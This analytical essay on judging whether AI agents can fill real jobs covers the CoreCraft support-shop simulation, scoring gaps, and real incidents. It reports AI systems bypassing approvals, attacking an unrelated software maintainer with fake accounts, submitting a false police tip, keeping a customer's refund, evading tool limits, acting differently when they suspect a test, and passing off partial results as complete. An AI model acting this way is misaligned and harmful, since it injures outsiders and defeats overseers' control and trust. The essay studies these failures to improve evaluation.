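CoreCraft simulates the customer-support department of an online shop for computer parts. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains over 2,500 records of 14 kinds, including orders, products, support tickets, warranties and company policies. The agent has 23 tools, such as one for searching orders and one for processing returns. Each attempt runs in its own copy of the shop, which keeps the agent's changes until the attempt ends.

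*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same shop, adds that people with customer-support experience designed the tasks. In the simplest tasks, the agent has to find a fact, such as the number of refunds in July 2025. In a harder one, a customer has ordered a processor, a motherboard and memory that may not work together, and the agent has to find the problem and the cheapest fix. Experts also wrote a rubric for each task, and a language model judges the agent's final response against it.

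The shop's records are less tidy than most simulated ones. Timestamps conflict, some records are incomplete, and one search tool returns at most ten results without warning that there are more. When GPT-5.2 had to find all the November orders for a product, it got ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A representative would probably learn to search again after making that mistake once, so CoreCraft tests a small piece of job knowledge that many simulations don't require.

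Mehta and colleagues trained the language model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 of the tasks, with 16 attempts at each, using a version of the GRPO method. On 150 other tasks, its pass rate rose from 25.37 to 36.76 percent, or by about 17 tasks. A pass requires meeting every criterion in the rubric. Those 150 tasks are set in the same shop, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its tools and policies. The results on outside tests are therefore more informative:

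| Test | What it involves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, simple | Making one correct tool call | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, parallel | Making several correct tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serving shoppers by looking up records and applying policies | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | 108 long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most impressive of these, because its tasks, such as grading coursework or managing cloud software, have little to do with selling computer parts. The model also became more dependable, passing 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10 before training.

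Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to three features of CoreCraft: varied and difficult tasks, which the rest of the shop exists to support; rubrics written by experts; and workflows that resemble real professional work. The training clearly taught GLM 4.6 something general, but the experiment doesn't show which feature was responsible. Testing that would require training the same model in a version of the shop without one of the features. All six researchers work for Surge AI, which benefits commercially if buyers believe that expert-made environments are worth paying for. Jeong and Yoon's software-generated companies also produced gains on outside tests, so transfer doesn't always require expert authorship.

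### O*NET's entry for the job

O*NET lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives, an occupation with 2.8 million US employees. The importance ratings used here run from 3.2 out of 5 for recommending improvements to 4.7 for conferring with customers. They come from O*NET's release 30.3, as republished in Singulariki's *Keep records of customer interactions or transactions* and *Maintain financial or account records*. A later release, from August 2026, may have changed some of these ratings.

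The older release behind VAView's *Customer Service Representatives* lists refunding money and investigating complaints as supplemental tasks, presumably because many representatives work for employers that assign those tasks to someone else. A simulation built only from the "core" tasks would omit both and give a strange picture of the job. CoreCraft includes them, which is one advantage of asking people who have done the job.

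The rest of O*NET's entry describes work that depends heavily on other people. Everyone surveyed uses the telephone every day, and 42 percent deal with unpleasant, angry or discourteous people every day. More than half call teamwork extremely important. The six work styles listed are optimism, empathy, self-control, social orientation, cooperation and dependability. O*NET also scores broad work activities. On the 0-to-100 scale in Resumeship's *Customer Service Representatives*, communicating with supervisors, peers or subordinates scores highest at 90, just ahead of working with computers at 89.

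Four duties follow from this description but are missing from O*NET's task list. Warning colleagues about a recurring fault and calming a distressed caller are largely contextual performance, and refusing an improper request and noticing fraud are judgment duties.

O*NET doesn't rate these four, so each takes its weight from the closest work activity. A score of s on the 100-point scale becomes 1 + 4 × s/100 on the five-point scale. Calming a caller takes its weight from resolving conflicts (score 75, weight 4.0), warning colleagues from communicating with colleagues (90, 4.6), refusing from checking compliance with standards (52, 3.1), and noticing fraud from monitoring for problems (66, 3.6).

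### Fifteen duties and their states

The table leaves out two of the 13 listed tasks because they mainly belong to other industries. One is reviewing insurance policies. The other is preparing contract forms and disconnecting services, although it also includes changes of address, which a shop would need to handle.

The classification is an interpretation of public documents, and Surge AI has not confirmed it. It uses the four states of a duty. A duty is "present but not needed" if the papers show the means or the occasion for it but describe no task that requires it, and "not stated" if the papers don't give enough information to decide.

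| Duty | Weight | State | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On O*NET's list** | | | |
| Give information, take orders and complaints | 4.7 | Scored | Tasks require "professional customer-facing responses" |
| Keep records of customer contacts | 4.5 | Present but not needed | There is a tool called "updateTicketStatus", but no described task asks for a record |
| Check that changes were made | 4.4 | Present but not needed | Changes "are reflected in subsequent queries", so the agent can check but need not |
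| Contact customers with answers or news | 4.2 | Scored | A shipment email should include "clear customer next steps" |
| Refund money or exchange goods | 4.2 | Needed but not scored | There is a tool called "processReturn", but "the final response is evaluated" |
| Work out charges and take payment | 4.2 | Scored | Multi-step tasks include "compute totals" |
| Refer unresolved complaints | 4.1 | Not stated | An employee database has departments and permissions, but no referral is described |
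| Sell additional products | 3.9 | Present but not needed | The records include "promotions", but no task asks the agent to sell |
| Compare disputed goods with invoices | 3.6 | Not stated | No mention of invoices |
| Investigate whether a complaint is valid | 3.6 | Scored | Tasks include "determining refund eligibility" |
| Recommend improvements | 3.2 | Not stated | No mention |
| **Outside the list** | | | |
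| Warn colleagues about a recurring fault | 4.6 | Not stated | A task begins "There has been a product recall", after someone else has found the fault |
| Calm a distressed caller | 4.0 | Absent | A run lasts until "the agent produces a final response" |
| Refuse an improper request | 3.1 | Not stated | "Exposing customer PII" (personal information) is a known failure, but no criterion for refusing appears |
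| Notice fraud | 3.6 | Present but not needed | A ticket says a son "took my card without permission", but the task is only to relabel tickets |

The papers differ on whether the shop has staff. Ritchie and colleagues describe an employee database, but employees are not among the 14 kinds of record that Mehta and colleagues list a month later. Even if the database is still there, knowing a colleague's name and department doesn't let the agent send that colleague a complaint and get an answer. Passing on difficult cases is a routine part of the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* lists referring customers to supervisors or more experienced employees as a typical duty.

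"Absent" may be too strong a label for calming a caller, since a written apology can be kind and a rubric could reward it. But in the earlier paper's tests, the agent got one message, could make any number of tool calls and gave one response. It couldn't find out whether an apology helped, or try something else if the apology made the customer angrier. Mehta and colleagues mention "simulated customers", but they don't describe a customer who answers the agent.

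The fraud entry shows that an agent can have the chance to perform a duty during a task without being scored on it. The parent's ticket reports an unauthorised payment and asks for a refund. The agent's assignment was to find tickets labelled "other" that should be labelled "returns", and GPT-5 failed because it missed this one. An agent that relabelled the ticket would have done its assignment, whether or not it told anyone about the unauthorised payment. A good representative would probably also ask the payments team what to do, since the parent may be telling the truth or may regret the purchase.

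Checking refund eligibility can require saying no, as refusing an improper request does, but it usually means comparing a purchase date with a return window. When a caller knows an order number and asks for the delivery address, the representative has to consider who is asking and why.

### How much of the job the score covers

The 11 listed tasks in the table have a total weight of 44.6. Four of them are scored, with a combined weight of 4.7 + 4.2 + 4.2 + 3.6 = 16.7, so the weighted share is

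16.7 / 44.6 = 37 percent.

The four other duties add 15.3 to the total weight and nothing to the scored weight, so the share falls to

16.7 / (44.6 + 15.3) = 28 percent.

The figure falls nine points because CoreCraft's papers show no scoring of any of the four additional duties. The size of the drop depends on the auditor's choices. Halving the borrowed weights raises the lower figure to 32 percent, and is reasonable because each work activity is broader than the duty it stands in for. Adding four more unscored duties of similar weight would reduce the lower figure to 22 percent. Counting the two omitted tasks as unscored would lower the original figures to 32 and 25 percent.

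Weighting duties by importance makes almost no difference. Counting every duty equally gives 36 percent instead of 37, and 27 percent instead of 28, because representatives rate nearly everything they do as important. An auditor short of time can skip the weights and focus on the classification.

The two most doubtful entries are keeping records and making refunds. The training paper describes a judge that reads the final response. If that is all the judge sees, an agent that falsely reported a refund could earn the same reward as one that actually made the refund. But Ritchie and colleagues accepted either a correct answer or a completed action as success, and the shop logs every change an agent makes. If the judge in training also saw those logs, and some tasks asked for records, both duties would be scored. Each would then add about ten percentage points to the first share and seven to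 the second.

| Reading | Listed tasks | All 15 duties |
|---|---|---|
| As classified above | 37% | 28% |
| Records and refunds scored | 57% | 42% |
| Every "not stated" duty scored as well | 81% | 73% |

The last row is a very generous reading, but nothing in the papers rules it out. Based on the published descriptions, the share for all 15 duties could therefore be anywhere from 28 to 73 percent. Someone with the task files could narrow that range in a day or two by searching the rubrics for referrals, refusals and warnings, and by checking what the judge sees. A buyer should ask Surge AI to run these checks before relying on any figure in the table.

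A low share also doesn't mean that an agent trained in CoreCraft will neglect the other duties. After training there, GLM 4.6 improved on τ²-Bench Retail, where a simulated customer replies to the agent, even though it may never have practised conversation in CoreCraft. Better searching and more careful use of policies could explain the gain, but both would also help real customers.

Even when the rubric scores a duty, an agent may lose little reward for violating it. The training reward is the proportion of criteria that the response meets, all weighted equally. Under a ten-criterion rubric, a reply that promises a refund against company policy but meets the other nine criteria still receives 0.9. The stricter pass rate would count that reply as a failure, but the model is not trained on the pass rate.

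### What Surge AI could repair cheaply

Refunds and records would be the easiest to fix, because the copy of the shop already holds the final state of every order and ticket. A program could compare only the relevant entries with the correct ones and leave the judge to grade the prose.

To include the work of checking that changes were made, the simulation needs a tool that sometimes fails. The return tool could occasionally report success without changing the order, so the agent would find out only by looking at the order again. The agent should then get credit for telling the customer that the refund hasn't gone through yet. Ritchie and colleagues already plan to add tools with intermittent failures.

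For fraud, adding one criterion to the existing ticket task would be enough to start. Testing refusals requires matched pairs of episodes. In one copy, the person asking for a delivery address is the account holder, and in the other it is a former partner whose access the account holder has cancelled. Fifty pairs would add 100 tasks, or about 9 percent, to the 1,150 that Mehta and colleagues used. At the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees reported, the new tasks would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

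Referrals and warnings take a little more work to simulate. The shop needs departments with responsibilities, a way to message them, and faults that nobody has pointed out. For example, a builder could plant five tickets about the same power supply among several hundred others. In a second version, the five failures should have unrelated causes, so the agent doesn't learn to raise an alarm whenever a product name recurs. This would test whether an agent can find a pattern in a database, which is somewhat easier than noticing on Thursday that a caller's complaint sounds like one from Monday. Testing the harder skill would require episodes that last for days.

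### What would be hard to repair

An agent can practise calming callers with a language model playing the customer, but simulated customers tend to be too polite. The agent could learn phrases that soothe a mildly upset simulated caller but would infuriate a real one.

People could play the callers instead, and their wages would be surprisingly affordable. Ten minutes for each of 16 attempts at 1,000 tasks comes to about 2,700 hours, or about $57,000 at $21.53 an hour, the median US wage for customer service representatives. But training would have to wait for people to finish talking, and people paid to sound distressed about a graphics card wouldn't actually feel distressed. Recordings of real calls would supply the missing emotion, but they would require the callers' permission, and a recorded caller can't react to what the agent says. Builders would also have to choose what counts as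 success, since a caller who sounds calm at the end of the call may still never buy from the shop again.

Recommending improvements is difficult for a different reason. CoreCraft doesn't simulate the couriers, warehouse staff and several months of deliveries that determine whether a change to the packaging reduces breakages. An expert can judge whether the suggestion sounds sensible, and a rubric can easily reward it if it does. But training on the expert's opinion alone would teach an agent to make suggestions that sound good to experts, and it could soon produce more of them than a support department has time to try.

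## Testing whether agents behave differently when consequences are real

The first six checks look for things that a builder left out and could mostly put back. The seventh concerns three things that no simulation can fully contain: lasting consequences, people who can be harmed, and someone who has to answer for the result. CoreCraft, for example, discards its copy of the shop after every attempt, along with any damage the agent did. An agent that deletes the wrong folder in a simulated office gets a low score and starts again in a new copy of the office, whereas an administrative assistant who makes the same mistake may spend a week apologising and rebuilding the folder.

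### What a reset could teach

Suppose an agent working as an assistant in a simulated office needs the office manager's approval to book the boardroom, and the manager isn't answering. In six of eight attempts, the agent tells the director that the booking is waiting for approval. In the other two, it books the room through the manager's account, which somebody left signed in. If the scoring program checks only whether the room is booked, each bypass earns 1 and each honest delay earns 0. As in the earlier GRPO example, each bypass then gets a credit of 0.75 and each delay gets −0.25, so training makes the bypass more likely.

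In a real office the manager would probably find out, and the assistant might lose the director's trust or the job. The simulation resets before these consequences can affect the score. After thousands of such episodes, an agent may treat a restriction as just another obstacle to finishing the task. It may also learn to assume that people are fictional, because in simulated training they always are.

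A builder can reverse the first lesson without harming anyone by scoring each bypass −1 instead of 1. The average reward then becomes −0.25, so each bypass gets a credit of −0.75 and each delay gets 0.25. But this only works for shortcuts the builder foresaw.

Pilots also train in simulators where a crash kills nobody, but they arrive with a fear of dying and know which aircraft is real, so they don't fly carelessly afterwards. An agent has no salary or reputation to lose even in a real job, so real stakes can restrain it only if it has learned to give weight to what happens to other people.

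### One shop, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a startup that tests agents by having them run businesses, has tried the same job in simulation and in the real world. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), its researchers Backlund and Petersson gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500. Each agent ordered stock by email, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee, while an equation determined how much customers bought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, and its worst run ended at $476. The one person who tried the task finished with $844.

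Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

Most of the real shop's failures could not have happened in the simulation. Customers talked the agent into discounts, and it kept a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees even though they were nearly all of its customers. It sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. For a time it told people to pay into an account it had invented. In one run of the simulation, though, the agent mistakenly decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The real shop's agent showed similar confusion when it announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

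In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking stock and costs, and an AI manager supervised the shopkeeper. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. The agents were still willing to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that such contracts are illegal in the US, where they have been banned since 1958. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. At *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded another version of the shopkeeper to give away much of its stock, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

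These failures point more to the people missing from the simulation than to the missing consequences. A simulation that replaces people with an equation leaves out haggling, forged documents and proposals for illegal contracts. The consequences were equally real in both phases, and the shop improved when it got better models, tools and procedures.

Vending-Bench later added customers who complain. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. The models, instructions and customers all differed between the simulated and real shops, so comparing them can't show whether models cheat fictional customers but are overly generous to real ones. Testing this would require running the same model under the same instructions in both shops and counting the refunds.

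### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more direct evidence about whether an agent acts differently towards real people. In July 2026, it was testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a hacking exercise where the agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the agent went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

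In the worst case, the agent submitted harmful code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. The agent may have acted this way because it thought it was practising. It called the people it was targeting "personas", but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which it described the code-sharing site GitHub as "genuinely real".

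To test this explanation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the agent from just before it submitted the code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary of their earlier work. The researchers edited this agent's summary to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. A program with no internet connection simulated the replies to the agent's actions, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

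The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 additions the agent carried on with the attack in every replay. When the researchers asked it directly about the same situations, after about four additions it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

The agent's answers about whether the maintainer was real changed with the evidence, but its conduct didn't, which suggests that a mistaken belief didn't cause the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the agent engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let the task continue. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in models' answers, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. One was that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, whereas a person with ordinary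 scruples would take the same premise as a reason to stop.

The agent stopped much more often when the summary included an explicit order not to attack as well as the facts. It continued in only 3 of 25 replays, though with so few replays the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent. This is somewhat reassuring for employers, but most human employees wouldn't need to be told not to attack a stranger.

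The replay is limited evidence because it was also a simulation, and an agent's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it "believed" while working. Anthropic got a somewhat different result when it replayed an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 had published harmful software on the real internet after its instructions said it had no internet access. Making the setting look more real didn't meaningfully change the agent's conduct, but unambiguous evidence that it was real did make it stop. So the idea that it thought it was practising may be partly right, though it needed far more evidence to treat people as real than to treat them as fictional.

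Two other models in Anthropic's earlier incidents behaved differently. An internal research model stopped as soon as it recognised that its target was real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran the same situation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. Opus 4.7 had misjudged its authority, so a more realistic simulation of the company would not have helped.

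### Newer models and what stopped them

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each offering a chance to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
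| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often than it did, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The agents' reasons for not attacking, in the third column, matter as much as the attack rates in the second, because an agent that stops when it can't create an account may continue when it can. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of 0 percent, but Opus 5.5's reasons are more reassuring.

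The rates depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's own simulation of the earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Both sets of results show an improvement, but an employer asking how often Opus 5 would do something like this could get an answer of 1 percent or 30 percent.

### Two kinds of awareness

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. In 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models mentioned this far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

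A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs, suspects a test in 90 percent of them, and never misbehaves when it suspects one. All the misconduct then comes from the other 10 percent of runs, so its rate when it suspects nothing is

0.01 / 0.10 = 10 percent.

An evaluator could report the misconduct rate for only the runs in which the model didn't seem to suspect a test, but that would leave just 30 of the 300 runs. Even if none of those 30 showed misconduct, the true rate could still be about 10 percent. Some of them may also be misclassified, since a model doesn't always write down what it has noticed.

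An agent that suspects its surroundings are fake may also do things it would avoid if it thought its actions had real effects, which makes the test exaggerate the danger. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It was right, so its 32 percent attack rate is hard to interpret, although the attacks still broke its instructions.

Such results still matter for real work, because models sometimes mistake it for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's real internal traffic. At that rate, an agent handling 1,000 real requests a month would suspect that about eight were fictional. If it behaves worse toward people it thinks are fictional, it will sometimes behave that way toward real people.

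The earlier checks have the same problem, though less severely. An agent that recognises a matched pair about confidential interview notes as a test may pass it and still send the notes to the wrong colleague during real work. Evaluators can make this less likely by copying real requests closely and by asking the agent afterwards what it thought the task was for. Asking during the task would reveal that it was a test.

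### Forms that reached real people

The incidents described so far involved agents whose job was to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers conduct closer to office work. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required payment or a credential, and evaded limits on one of their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the conduct much less severe than in the hacking incidents.

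In the best-known case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

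Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. By submitting one, the model arguably obeyed every written rule but did something any office temp would know not to do. In a simulated workplace, the same action would look like a success because a plausible message was in the right box, and the reset would then delete the message.

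*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) describes another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped short of doing so. The restriction already existed and the model didn't follow it, so a longer list of rules would not have been enough.

The police complained about Anthropic rather than the model. Anthropic had to answer for the false tip, but only afterward, and the model learned nothing from it. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

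### Other explanations for the incidents

None of these incidents separates the effect of missing workplace norms from other possible causes. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left AISI's exercise with no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the agents towards more transgressive methods. It also reports that AISI had not previously been sure that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against manipulating people. An agent that practised only on solvable tasks may not have learned to say that a task is impossible and stop, as an office worker usually can, but neither AISI nor Anthropic tested this explanation.

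The summer's incidents also had different immediate causes. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped them together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring might well have prevented most of the harm, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the agents attempted what they did.

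Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's earlier incident and found no single cause. Some training runs contained such reasoning, but it didn't become more common as training went on. This counts against the idea that the model learned it directly from resets and fictional people, at least in Anthropic's environments. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it on a separate test, so what agents practise can help. Järviniemi and colleagues still suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but they say their evidence is indirect.

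### An experiment on resets

A developer could test the hypothesis by training three copies of one model on the same office tasks, with the same restrictions and the same tempting ways around them:

- The first copy gets a fresh office after every task, and the score covers only the result.
- The second also gets a fresh office each time, but the score falls immediately if it bypasses a restriction.
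- The third works in an office that runs for several simulated weeks. The score doesn't penalise the bypass itself, but a manager who discovers one refuses later requests, and a colleague whose file the agent overwrote can't deliver a report the agent needs.

The developer would then give all three copies, and the untrained original, new restrictions of a kind none had practised on. If the first copy bypasses these more often than the original does, and the third doesn't, resets probably do encourage bypassing. If the second does as well as the third, builders can score bypasses instead of simulating weeks of office life. If all four behave alike, the hypothesis is wrong for that model, and the developer should look elsewhere for the cause of any misconduct.

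Testing the effect of fictional people is harder. The developer would have to vary whether the agent thinks a colleague is real while keeping everything else the same, and AISI's replay suggests that an agent's stated view may have little to do with what it does next. The final test also has to be convincing enough that the agent doesn't recognize it as a test. A limited trial in a real role avoids that difficulty, but any mistake the agent makes will affect real people.

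## Trying the agent in the real role and assigning the remaining duties

An agent can pass every earlier check without having worked with the people in the office it is about to join. The last step is to try it there, starting with work where mistakes would do little harm, and to decide who will handle the duties the simulation left out. Some of these duties will be unexpected, because people often notice them only when nobody does them.

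### An AI teammate in over 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, which spent five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It had its own account, took part in group chats, and could read shared documents, file bug reports and schedule meetings, often without being asked. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including people who disliked it.

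Some users found the agent very helpful. It located a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. It also found a software fault in a way that one user thought no human would have tried.

Many of the agent's failures involved rules that nobody had written down. It treated every shared file as current, so one team arrived in the morning to many comments about "errors" that were only differences between versions. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone told the team that a poster was coming along well, the agent posted a link to it, though the poster's maker didn't want anyone to see it unfinished.

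People also disagreed about how the agent should behave towards them. One user was alarmed when it privately objected to the tone of a sarcastic joke, while another admired it for pushing back when an engineering lead criticised it in public. It also offered to arrange meetings for people who were happily debating in chat, so somebody had to turn down a meeting with a colleague.

Once people stopped trusting the agent, they worked around it. One person ignored it, and others moved conversations about hiring to chats it couldn't read. Another noticed that colleagues no longer answered calls for help, because the agent had replied and they assumed it was handling the problem. A simulation that resets after every task could not have revealed these changes in people's habits. Several users thought the agent should earn authority the way a junior employee does, by first doing easy tasks well.

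The study shows what can go wrong but not how often. It relies on interviews with 17 people, four of whom had used the agent for only a week. The company was unusually keen on AI. The agent was also unusually forward, so a quieter one might avoid many of these problems. Some of the people who wrote the paper also built Team Agent, although separate researchers ran the interviews and the analysis.

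### Articulation work

Strauss (1988), in *The Articulation of Project Work*, uses the term articulation work for the effort of fitting tasks together so that the work keeps moving. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work* gives the example of a host who forgets to order a speaker's projector, so somebody has to find out whether there is time to print handouts. Strauss describes secretaries on research projects as "usually unsung" coordinators who do a lot of this work without a formal assignment. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, add that people see work only through indicators, such as a finished object. A list of completed tasks is also an indicator, and it shows very little articulation work.

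When an agent takes over the listed tasks, the unlisted ones can fall to whoever is nearby. For example, if a visitor's train is late, an agent that runs the calendar can move the meeting. But the lunch order and the tour a colleague had promised were never in the calendar, so the receptionist or the director has to rearrange them.

Using an agent also creates articulation work. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) cites a study in which academics who worked with generative AI had to keep splitting up tasks, monitoring the output and adapting to the system's limitations. Team Agent's users had to clear up its comments and decide which conversations to withhold from it.

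Agents can do some of this work, as Team Agent did when it found the lost document. Xu and colleagues distinguish producing a report once from taking responsibility for it at every deadline, which includes following revisions and chasing missing information. An agent that takes on that responsibility relieves people of much more work. A trial should therefore record the time spent by everyone the agent affects, not only by the person whose tasks it does.

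### How firms run agents, and when they change their minds

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Among those who answered each question, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied on people to check its work. Teams also limited the damage an agent could do, for example by giving it read-only access or letting employees use it before customers did. These data are from 2025, and the newest agents can safely take many more steps on some tasks.

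More recent surveys show that people still check much of what agents do. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a Dynatrace survey which found that people at large enterprises verified 69 percent of agents' decisions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 software developers, 63 percent required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Some narrow work needs much less supervision. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that ServiceNow's agents resolve more than 90 percent of its simplest internal IT problems without a person, though ServiceNow sells such agents.

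Some companies have reversed staffing decisions they had tied to AI. In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 customer service job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, and admitted that it had been wrong to call the roles redundant. The staff's union said calls had been increasing. The payments company Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again the same year, after its chief executive said that concentrating on cost had lowered quality. It also kept its AI assistant. The research firm Gartner forecasts that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027.

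### What checking costs

Checking limits how much time an agent can save, however good it is. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, shows this with OpenAI's figures for GDPval. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's answer, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce one. Even if every answer were perfect, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to

404 / (109 + 4.5) = 3.6 times.

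OpenAI had announced a speedup of roughly 100 times, counting only the model's time. A newer model would barely raise the limit on the speedup unless its work were also quicker to review.

Reviewers can save time by checking only the work most likely to be wrong, if the agent helps them identify it. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested several models on six kinds of document work from financial services. Without confidence ratings, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to check and would have had to check everything. When the models had to cite their sources and rate their confidence, reviewers could check 49 percent of the work and still keep errors within 1 percent in 17 of 20 setups. Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, so a real office would probably have to check more.

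An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 got 72.8 percent right and Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. To raise the combined accuracy of agent and clinician to 76 percent, clinicians would have to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

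Reviewers can also relax too early. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30 percent of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when its instructions gave the true rate, but when they gave the rate as 3 percent, it checked far less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. The experiment used one AI reviewer and no people, but a person who has just read 50 good drafts may well do the same.

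### When delegation pays

Suppose an assistant prepares 1,000 meetings a year, booking each one and sending the papers to the attendees. The serious error is sending papers to someone who shouldn't have them. Preparing a meeting takes 15 minutes by hand, 9 minutes with an agent if the assistant checks everything, and 3 minutes with an agent if the assistant only takes a quick look. The table, which uses invented figures, adds the time spent dealing with errors to the time spent on the work.

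| Method | Hours of work | Serious errors | Total if an error costs 2 hours | Total at 20 hours | Total at 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 250 | 2 | 254 | 290 | **450** |
| Agent, full check | 150 | 4 | 158 | **230** | 550 |
| Agent, quick look | 50 | 24 | **98** | 530 | 2,450 |

Each method takes the least total time at one of the three values for time lost per error. The best method changes at what Lijo calls the "break-even defect cost", which is the time saved divided by the number of extra errors. A full check saves 100 hours over working by hand and adds two errors, so it saves time overall if each error loses less than 50 hours. A quick look saves another 100 hours but adds another 20 errors, so it is better than a full check only if each error loses less than 5 hours.

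The assistant could therefore give public agendas a quick look, check draft contracts fully, and send out candidates' interview notes by hand. Someone who considered only time would choose the quick look for all three.

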